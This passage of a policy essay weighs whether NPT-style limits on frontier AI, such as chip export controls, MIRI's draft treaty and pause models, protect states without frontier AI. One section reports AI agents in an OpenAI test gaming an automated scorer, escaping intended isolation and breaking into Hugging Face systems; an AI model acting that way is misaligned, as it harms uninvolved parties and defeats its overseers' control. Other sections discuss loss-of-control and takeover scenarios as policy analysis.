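Iran may provide a new test. If it left the treaty and Saudi Arabia followed within a year or two, despite American objections, that would be strong evidence that Saudi membership had depended on Iran's. If Saudi Arabia stayed, as South Korea did after 2003, American protection or the fear of losing it would more likely explain its membership.

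## Whether keeping new frontier AI developers out protects the states left out

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance often borrow from the NPT. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling the supplies needed by frontier AI developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models of their time. Nearly all of these developers are in the United States and China. Most other governments are in roughly the position of a non-nuclear state in 1968, without the technology and with neighbours who might one day get it. If the treaty's defenders are right that non-nuclear states gain most from limiting proliferation, states without frontier AI might also gain most from keeping new developers out.

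### Controls on chips

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies worldwide at many steps in the production of AI chips, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. A government with power over one of those production steps can deny the chips to almost anyone. The United States has used this power against China since October 2022.

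American exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre abroad.

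A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends licensing to that practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to any data centre in the world that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold Belfield used in 2024 for a frontier training run. The rule therefore also affects companies that rent far too little computing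 power to train a frontier model.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Washington's stated reason is the risk that someone will divert the chips. None of the five states hosts a frontier developer, but the United States is restricting them mainly to hold back China, which already has frontier developers, rather than to stop them from starting their own. That is closer to what Kroenig's theory predicts a great power will do than to what Aiken wanted.

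China can still buy some American chips. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters apply for licences if, among other conditions, they ship China no more than half as much of a product as they ship to American customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the nearest thing in American law to an NPT-style exchange, never took full effect. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025, setting up a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how countries willing to take certain safety and security measures would get the most advanced American models and the chips to train them. Industry and several allies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally removed most of the rule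 in November 2026. States outside the frontier can still buy American technology, but no agreed conditions entitle them to it.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as "a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for AI". An International AI Agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, promote research and share the benefits. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Governments would first give every such chip an identity number and record it in a registry. Later they would add random audits, and eventually security features built into the chips.

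Any country could qualify, whereas the NPT closed its list of nuclear-weapon states in 1967. In practice, the expense would exclude nearly every country. Belfield thinks a frontier training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. He also proposes that the United States and its allies pool their frontier training in one project. A country outside that alliance could then obey every rule and still only buy frontier AI rather than develop it.

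According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that schemes run by a club of advanced states could divide countries into classes, as critics say the nuclear regime does. Belfield proposes giving states chips and shared benefits in return for not developing frontier AI. That may be enough for a government that never hoped to reach the frontier, but it would be a poor offer to one that did.

### A neighbour with its own frontier model

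The defenders' first premise, that a new nuclear arsenal most threatens the states within its reach, does not carry over to AI because a model has no comparable range. Someone with a model that is good at finding software flaws can attack a bank on another continent as easily as one across the border. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, expect criminal misuse, job losses and hostile military uses to reach countries whether or not they host leading developers. Thailand therefore has no more reason to fear cybercrime committed with a Malaysian model than with a Canadian one.

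Distance matters more when armies use AI, because tanks and most drones cannot go far. Winter-Levy and Leicht write about "middle powers" such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which are rich or capable enough to matter but cannot build frontier AI alone. They warn that even smaller states or armed groups with advanced AI could outmatch the older weapons of a middle power that lacked it. A hostile neighbour would then be dangerous because of the models it used, whoever had trained them.

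Data centres can also endanger the countries around them. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, which the attackers justified by saying the computers supported one side's military operations. The resulting outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. This danger is local, but it came from commercial cloud computing, which a ban on new frontier developers would leave in place.

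Few, if any, regional rivals are both at the frontier of AI. The United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's computing power, according to Winter-Levy and Leicht. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and three European ones. France has a national developer, Mistral, and Canada has Cohere, but their models are well behind the frontier and their neighbours are mostly allies. In the rivalries that drive nuclear fears, such as India and Pakistan or Saudi Arabia and Iran, at most one side seems to have any prospect of training a frontier model soon. No pair of rivals outside the United States and China could therefore agree to mutual restraint in AI, as Argentina and Brazil did with nuclear weapons.

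The premise that an arms race is expensive applies more readily to AI. Suppose that reaching the frontier takes $300 billion over five years, or $60 billion a year. That is 0.24 per cent of national income for a country with an annual income of $25 trillion and 12 per cent for one with $500 billion. A race would be ruinous for the smaller country, and Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that an underfunded attempt could leave it in an unprofitable second tier. It is therefore unlikely to try, and limits would save it money only if its government would otherwise have done so. The NPT would likewise have saved Tunisia money only if Tunisia had been about to build a bomb it could not afford.

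### What a country could still have after promising to abstain

The main weakness of the analogy with nuclear weapons is that a state could promise not to train frontier models and still use them, by subscribing to an American one or downloading a Chinese one. A state that keeps its NPT promise has no bomb of its own, and nobody will sell it one.

The downloads are possible because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone with suitable computers can then use and alter these "open-weight" models. Stauffacher notes that China releases several of its leading models this way and that Switzerland has a fully open model called Apertus. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, although export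 controls may still work at certain other points.

Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance each year of a crippling cyberattack by its neighbour. The chance would rise to 10 per cent if the neighbour trained its own frontier model, or to 9 per cent if it used a subscription or a downloaded model instead. A promise by the neighbour not to become a developer would then lower the risk by one percentage point. A promise not to have the capability at all would lower it by eight points, but inspectors would find that very hard to verify because they cannot see every copy of a downloaded file, as they can a data centre that uses as much power as a city.

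A neighbour's promise not to develop frontier AI would protect a state more if the models the neighbour could buy or download were much less capable than those it could build, and remained so. An American company can refuse a customer, watch for attacks and close an account, so a neighbour that depends on subscriptions is somewhat less dangerous than one with its own developer. Open-weight models lack these safeguards, but they may be less capable.

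Several critics cited by Hatz reject the nuclear comparison, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the work. They also argue that people disagree about the risks of AI far more than about those of a nuclear explosion. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

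An NPT-style bargain is also harder to make for AI because the technology is general-purpose. A nuclear power station is at least different from a bomb, but an AI model that helps a hospital find weaknesses in its software can also help a criminal find them. Sharing the benefits of AI therefore means sharing some of the capability that the limits are meant to contain.

Another premise of the nuclear argument also applies to AI, but it leads to a different conclusion. Small states are worse than great powers at protecting themselves from a new nuclear arsenal, and Winter-Levy and Leicht think the same is true of AI. Good defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons increasingly depend on close relations with AI developers and reliable computing power, which most governments lack. But if a state is vulnerable because it has no frontier AI, it needs access to a model, and keeping its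 neighbour from training one does little to help.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Almost every government would like to keep terrorists from getting a model that could help them build a biological weapon. In their 2025 "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this one of their three main aims, along with deterrence between the great powers and American competitiveness. According to Hatz, the methods they propose include guarding chips, protecting model weights from theft and building misuse safeguards into models. A country with weak hospitals and few computer-security experts could easily gain more from these protections, relative to its size, than the United States would.

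Fewer frontier developers would mean fewer places from which to steal a model. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing its weights to a terrorist group, the chance of at least one such theft in three years is 54 per cent with five developers and 79 per cent with ten. Keeping five newcomers out would therefore help, but better security at the existing five would help more. If each of them cut its yearly risk to 1 per cent, the three-year risk would fall from 54 per cent to 14 per cent. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which means that none could be confident of stopping criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff.

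Theft matters less if developers publish similar models anyway. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that a model some way behind the frontier might be good enough for an attack but still too weak for defence, especially in biology and cybersecurity. If so, denying terrorists the newest model protects people only until a developer releases an open model good enough for an attack. The shared interest is in how carefully every developer, old or new, handles its models, and limiting the number of developers serves that interest only indirectly.

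### The danger of depending on someone else's AI

Many people who write about these states think they have more to fear from losing access to frontier AI than from a neighbour gaining it. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that a government can stockpile weapons or fuel but not AI, because every query to a frontier model runs on infrastructure controlled by a few companies and ultimately by the US government. A domestic data centre gives only partial protection, since its chips wear out and its models soon fall behind without updates. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that such dependence would expose a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere.

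On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the commerce secretary said the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

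Foreigners may not have been the real target, since Americans lost access as well. Transformer thinks the government wanted the models off the market for everybody, apparently because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and used export law because it was the available tool. Other governments still have good reason to worry, because a single order cut off their citizens' access with no means of appeal.

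Two weeks later, at the US government's request, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration has not published the framework it now uses for such decisions. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

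Winter-Levy and Leicht think such a cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armies need frontier AI to function. They expect the damage to grow as more services depend on frontier AI. They also expect governments to use that dependence as leverage in unrelated disputes. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with the United Kingdom over British food standards.

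They describe three ways to keep access. A country can ally closely with one of the two leaders, as Britain has; deal with both, as Malaysia does; or try to build its own frontier models, as France says it is doing. In each case, it needs something the leaders cannot easily replace. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, because every maker of advanced chips depends on its machines.

Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, published a bolder plan for middle powers in 2026. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and thinks this could make the United States overwhelmingly dominant. It therefore recommends that middle powers help America stay ahead of China in return for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refuses, it says they should be willing to sell their chips and chip-making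 equipment to China instead. As a last resort, it says they should demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse orders to crush them.

The plan has obvious weaknesses. A government that threatened to supply China with chips might lose American military protection long before it gained anything, and South Korea or Japan could hardly take that risk. Forethought admits that binding a superintelligence in this way might require the United States to give up control of it permanently, which Americans might well consider insane. But the plan does not require middle powers to train frontier models, because catching up looks too hard. It shares that feature with proposals to limit the number of developers, but differs from them on what the states that abstain should get in return.

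### What developing countries asked for in Geneva

In July 2026 delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 mostly developing countries, whose statement treats AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The bloc asked for money, training, technology and computing power, and predicted that the next divide would be over "access to the capacity to shape technology".

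Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many of these countries face between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador told the meeting that countries have a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. China had an interest in saying so, since it offers the alternative to American systems. But South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could become dependent on foreign AI, including systems that companies have trained on the countries' own national data.

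The Group of 77 endorsed AI safety and human oversight in general terms, but it wanted more countries to be able to develop the technology. Most of the governments that answered the UN's 1962 survey had asked for neighbours to promise restraint over nuclear weapons, but the Group of 77 made no such request about AI. A joint statement can hide disagreement, and a diplomat at a meeting about development will ask for development aid. Even so, if these governments feared a neighbour's frontier AI project as their predecessors feared a neighbour's bomb, some sign of that fear should probably have appeared.

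Stauffacher concludes that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the leaders in AI seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He wants a narrow agreement on those risks, combined with real and early help in using AI. He thinks the NPT is a warning because many developing countries believe its promise of peaceful nuclear technology brought them too little.

### How many suppliers a customer should want

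A non-nuclear state gains nothing from having more nuclear-armed states to choose from, unless one of them will protect it. A state without frontier AI is also a customer, and customers usually do better with more than one supplier. Suppose that each country with frontier developers has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off a given customer in some period, and a 2 per cent chance of letting a dangerous model escape. If these chances are independent, the customer's risks are:

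| Countries with frontier developers | Chance of losing all access | Chance that a dangerous model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |

If a cut-off and an escape would be equally bad, the customer is best off with two supplier countries. Adding the second lowers the risk of a cut-off by nine percentage points and raises the risk of an escape by two. Adding a third lowers the risk of a cut-off by less than one point and raises the risk of an escape by another two. If an escape would do five times as much damage as a cut-off, a single supplier is slightly better. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a government could reasonably oppose a large increase in the number of frontier developers and still want more than one country to have them.

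Many states without frontier AI may therefore gain from keeping out a fourth or fifth country, especially a careless one, but lose if export controls cripple AI development in China, the second country to reach the frontier and the main target of the chip rules. Malaysia buys from both the United States and China, and now needs American licences for its chips. It has reason to want Chinese developers to remain an alternative, and to want their most dangerous models kept from criminals.

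## Whether limits on the leading AI developers make other states safer

Keeping new developers out would still let the leading American and Chinese companies build increasingly capable models. Some researchers want to limit those companies too. This would resemble a nuclear freeze more than non-proliferation, because the leaders would keep what they have but stop building anything stronger. The NPT never froze the arsenals of its five nuclear-weapon states.

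States without frontier AI might gain more from a freeze that covers the leading developers than from a ban on newcomers. A leading developer could lose control of an AI system, which could then do harm in countries that had no say in building it. Even if the developer kept control, its government could use the lead to dominate other countries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an experiment to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, says that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and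 looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents accessed some of Hugging Face's internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until the weekend of 18 July, about ten days after the agents escaped. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI told it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

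Hugging Face had no part in the experiment and could not have prevented it. The victim was a company and the damage seems to have been modest, but similar agents could attack a foreign government, and the delay could then matter more than the damage. For example, if the target had been a Pakistani ministry during a crisis with India, Pakistan might well have blamed India. The law would not have settled responsibility quickly either, since HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds it unclear who is legally responsible for an agent's acts.

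Better reporting would help even if no developer slowed down. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes proposals for open incident reports and an international response centre. But the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, whereas supporters of a freeze mainly fear a system that nobody can switch off.

### If one country wins the race

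Even if humans keep control of advanced AI, other states are not safe if a single government has that control. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. A race to superintelligence then ends with one country gaining a decisive advantage over all the others, humans losing control of AI, or a lagging country attacking the leader and starting a major war.

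A middle power can back one of the superpowers and hope that it wins and treats its ally well, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Suppose that the superpower has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, then an 85 per cent chance of keeping control, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a ruinous war and a 70 per cent chance of respecting its ally's independence afterwards. With these invented figures, the chance of all four happening is about 29 per cent.

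Chatham House is more hopeful about siding with a superpower. It describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to negotiate access to advanced American models, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". This strategy works as long as the United States needs Emirati money and energy, but Forethought imagines an America that produces 99 per cent of the world's output, which would need very little from other countries.

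The danger of domination depends on the lead growing. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). That lead has not let the United States dictate to China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concedes that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can do most of the research.

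### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a freeze comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles.

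The draft limits how many calculations anyone may use to train a model. Training with fewer than 10²² calculations is unrestricted. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report its code and data, get approval and accept monitoring. Training with more than 10²⁴ is illegal, and further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, over ten times the maximum.

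Software is hard to inspect, so the treaty mostly controls chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so a smaller hidden cluster is not much of a threat. More efficient training or faster chips could make such a cluster more dangerous, so the treaty also restricts research into both.

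| | NPT | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the leaders | A promise to negotiate disarmament | No training above 10²⁴ calculations |
| What the leaders keep | Their arsenals | Their existing models |
| Compulsory inspections | Non-nuclear states only | All members, including the leaders |
| Who can veto an amendment | Each of the five nuclear-weapon states | The United States and China |
| Notice before leaving | Three months | Twelve months |

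The draft treats the leaders more strictly than the NPT does, but it gives them even more power over everyone else. Its Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, and would decide unanimously. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any monitored training run, so a university in Brazil would need American and Chinese permission to train a fairly small model. The council could add members, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can act quickly.

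If a state tried to build superintelligence, members could punish it with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrow cyberattacks or military strikes. The council would review afterwards whether a strike was necessary and proportionate. If these reviews also require unanimity, the council could not condemn an American strike without American consent, and governments that watched the bombing of Iran will probably notice this.

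Other countries can offer to join a pause in AI development in return for a better deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in just six months. If China paused too, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two superpowers to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

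### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have designed an agreement that does not need the United States or China to join at first. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could show their willingness without confronting anyone or taking on the burdens of a policy that was still too weak to work.

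The population requirement is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9 per cent of its people. To meet it, they would need India or several other populous countries, whose governments have mostly asked for more AI.

Members of the agreement would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country kept pursuing dangerous research, the members would together escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation. They would also treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat that could justify force in self-defence. Publishing the steps in advance is meant to make the response predictable, and acting together spreads any retaliation among the members.

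The coalition's strongest leverage would be the supply of chips. America's Nvidia designs most AI chips, but Taiwan's TSMC makes them on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The plan's designers hope that if the trade measures hurt enough, each superpower will see a chance to isolate its rival by joining first. The superpowers would then accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

That plan depends heavily on timing, because a government that expects to reach superintelligence within a few years might tolerate almost any sanctions to get there. The designers accept this, so their agreement extends to the use of force.

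### When stopping is in a superpower's own interest

No one would need to coerce the superpowers if they wanted to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. Racing is faster, but the paper assumes, based on surveys of experts, that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has none.

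If two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* is 1), each has an even chance of winning when both race or both pause. In the paper's main example, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning.

- If both pause, each scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- If one races alone, it scores 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.695 − 0.123*C*.
- The state that paused wins 18 per cent of the time but shares any disaster, so it scores 0.182 − 0.123*C*.
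- If both race, each scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 exceeds 0.695 − 0.123*C*, or when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 9.

| Harm from losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
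| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

With *C* at 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and with *C* at 4 it is an assurance game, like the two games between regional rivals. The prospect of a disaster that would hit both states takes the place of sanctions in the nuclear version, provided both governments believe in it. A smaller prize also helps. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 6.

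Unequal rivals behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. By the paper's formulas, the leader should pause once *C* is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The follower should pause only if *C* is above about 3.6, so between those values it keeps racing even though the leader has paused. Above 3.6 both pause, and the leader does not have to trust the follower.

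Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. It shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts *C* above 1.6.

The model also leaves out every other country, which greatly affects the value of a pause. In the model, a pause only delays superintelligence until it is safe, and one of the two superpowers still wins. For a third state, a race means a 15 per cent chance of disaster from losing control of superintelligence and an 85 per cent chance of domination by the winner. A mutual pause removes the risk of disaster but makes domination certain. The third state therefore gains if losing control would be worse than domination, as extinction surely would be. To be protected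 from domination as well, it would need a lasting ban or a say in what happens when the ban ends.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is much weaker than a moratorium, but it has a government behind it. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

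- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The compact does not limit training. It would have helped most with the ten days of confusion after the Hugging Face attack, because it includes a duty to report incidents. It would do little about domination, since a developer could meet all four of its conditions and still give its government an overwhelming lead.

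Burnham wants the G20 to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so a signed compact would cover nearly all frontier developers. But President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so British companies may wait as long for rules as companies elsewhere.

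American opposition could change. The United States opposed Ireland's first resolution on nuclear weapons in 1958 but was sponsoring a treaty ten years later. But Aiken was asking Washington to help restrain other countries, while Burnham is asking it to accept checks on its own companies.

### Leicht's case against trying

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that such efforts are mostly a waste because no American government will let other countries dictate its AI policy. He points out that the European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and that a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI went almost unnoticed by the people who matter. He adds that these campaigns do harm by letting American opponents of AI safety dismiss it as a foreign idea.

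He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for being honest about what coercing the superpowers would take, and uses it to explain why he thinks they cannot be coerced. Every member would be risking its economy on the others staying in, and each would benefit from leaving early. If Japan expected South Korea to accept an American offer and leave, Japan would have good reason to leave first. Washington is already applying this kind of pressure. It has drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could lose their place in an American AI coalition if they also join a Chinese one, according to Outlook Business' *China or US?*.

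Supporters of the coalition reply that it could impose heavy penalties on members that leave. They also think a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even a safe American victory would end its independence. They may be right, but few governments seem to hold that belief yet. Leicht himself expects that countries with a large part in making chips might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly enough. But he calls using that leverage "economically suicidal", so only a desperate government seems likely to try it.

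Leicht would rather have middle powers pursue their national interests by preparing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, protecting their workers' incomes and planning for a world with advanced AI. Most of this is worth doing whether or not the leading developers stop. These measures would have helped a country hit by agents like OpenAI's, but they would not help against a superintelligence that nobody could control. If MIRI is right about that danger, Leicht's programme would leave countries exposed to the most serious threat.

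Leicht has also discussed a bolder option, in which allied democracies build their own frontier models. He thinks this probably won't happen, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June. It would make the allies less dependent on the United States but add another competitor to the AI race, so a government that feared both domination and loss of control could not easily support it.

### What a freeze gives up

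Halting AI progress would also keep other states from gaining new benefits. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. A freeze would leave them less to adapt. They would still have some benefits, because MIRI's draft lets people go on using existing models and permits narrow work such as medical diagnosis.

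Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the risk. Suppose a ten-year freeze deprives a country of medical advances that would have saved 0.1 per cent of its people each year, or 1 per cent in all. If the freeze removes a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, it saves on average ten times as many lives as are lost to the delay, but if the chance was only 0.1 per cent, it saves a tenth as many. Lives saved and lost are equal when the chance is 1 per cent, or 2 per cent if the freeze only halves it. These figures leave out future generations, which would favour a freeze, and lost income, which would count against it.

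Experts disagree widely about that chance. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that present methods can keep more capable systems safe. This warning is about how little is known and doesn't estimate the chance.

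In poorer countries, the benefits of AI may seem more pressing. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, finds that officials there regard talk of extinction as abstract and Western, but respond at once to the fear of a second economic colonisation. They may be underestimating the risk. But if their countries accepted limits on AI, they would be giving up growth to reduce a danger that American and Chinese companies created, and it is reasonable for them to ask for something in return.

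### Freezing the leaders in place

A freeze could also make today's ranking permanent. MIRI's draft would let the leaders keep using models they trained with far more than 10²⁴ calculations, but no newcomer could legally train a model on that scale. The NPT's cutoff date similarly let China keep its bomb but barred India from joining as a nuclear-weapon state.

One reply is that a fixed lead is better than a growing one. If the United States is seven months ahead and both sides stop, other countries have time to adopt existing models. This is a good argument for a state that can buy or download those models, but a poor one if Washington cuts off its access.

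The other reply is that the freeze should be temporary. Finke studied how several arms-control and environmental treaties end and found that none set out conditions for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances if they gave four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

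Countries without frontier AI should care a great deal about who runs that organisation. In 1995 the non-nuclear states had a vote on a fixed date but still gave up their leverage under American pressure. If the United States and China alone decide when a freeze ends, they could lift it when it suits them and resume the race with everyone else as far behind as before. Amadori, who works at ControlAI, accepts that a ban would not solve the problem permanently but thinks it would give people decades to find an answer.

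### Who gains under each danger

If the danger is that AI kills everyone, a person in Chicago and a person in Accra gain equally from a freeze. The United States saves more lives than Ghana only because it has more people. A nuclear arsenal mainly endangers its owner's enemies, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger every country alike. States without frontier AI therefore have a larger net gain only because they give up less. All states lose some future benefits, but the leaders also lose their companies' profits and a chance of supremacy. Countries with weak defences gain more from preventing lesser accidents, such as an escaped agent breaking into hospital computers.

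If the danger is that one country will use AI to dominate the others, a freeze on the leading developers hurts the country that expected to win. Its main rival gains, and so do nearly all the states that could never have competed. Those states probably gain the most for their size, because they could not have resisted the winner. But they gain only if the freeze binds both superpowers, lasts, and does not lead the two to rule jointly.

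How much other states gain from limits on the leading AI developers depends on who they think would otherwise win the AI race. Britain might prefer an American victory to a treaty that gave China a veto over British universities. Iran, which the United States bombed twice in two years, would probably accept almost any treaty that kept America from winning.
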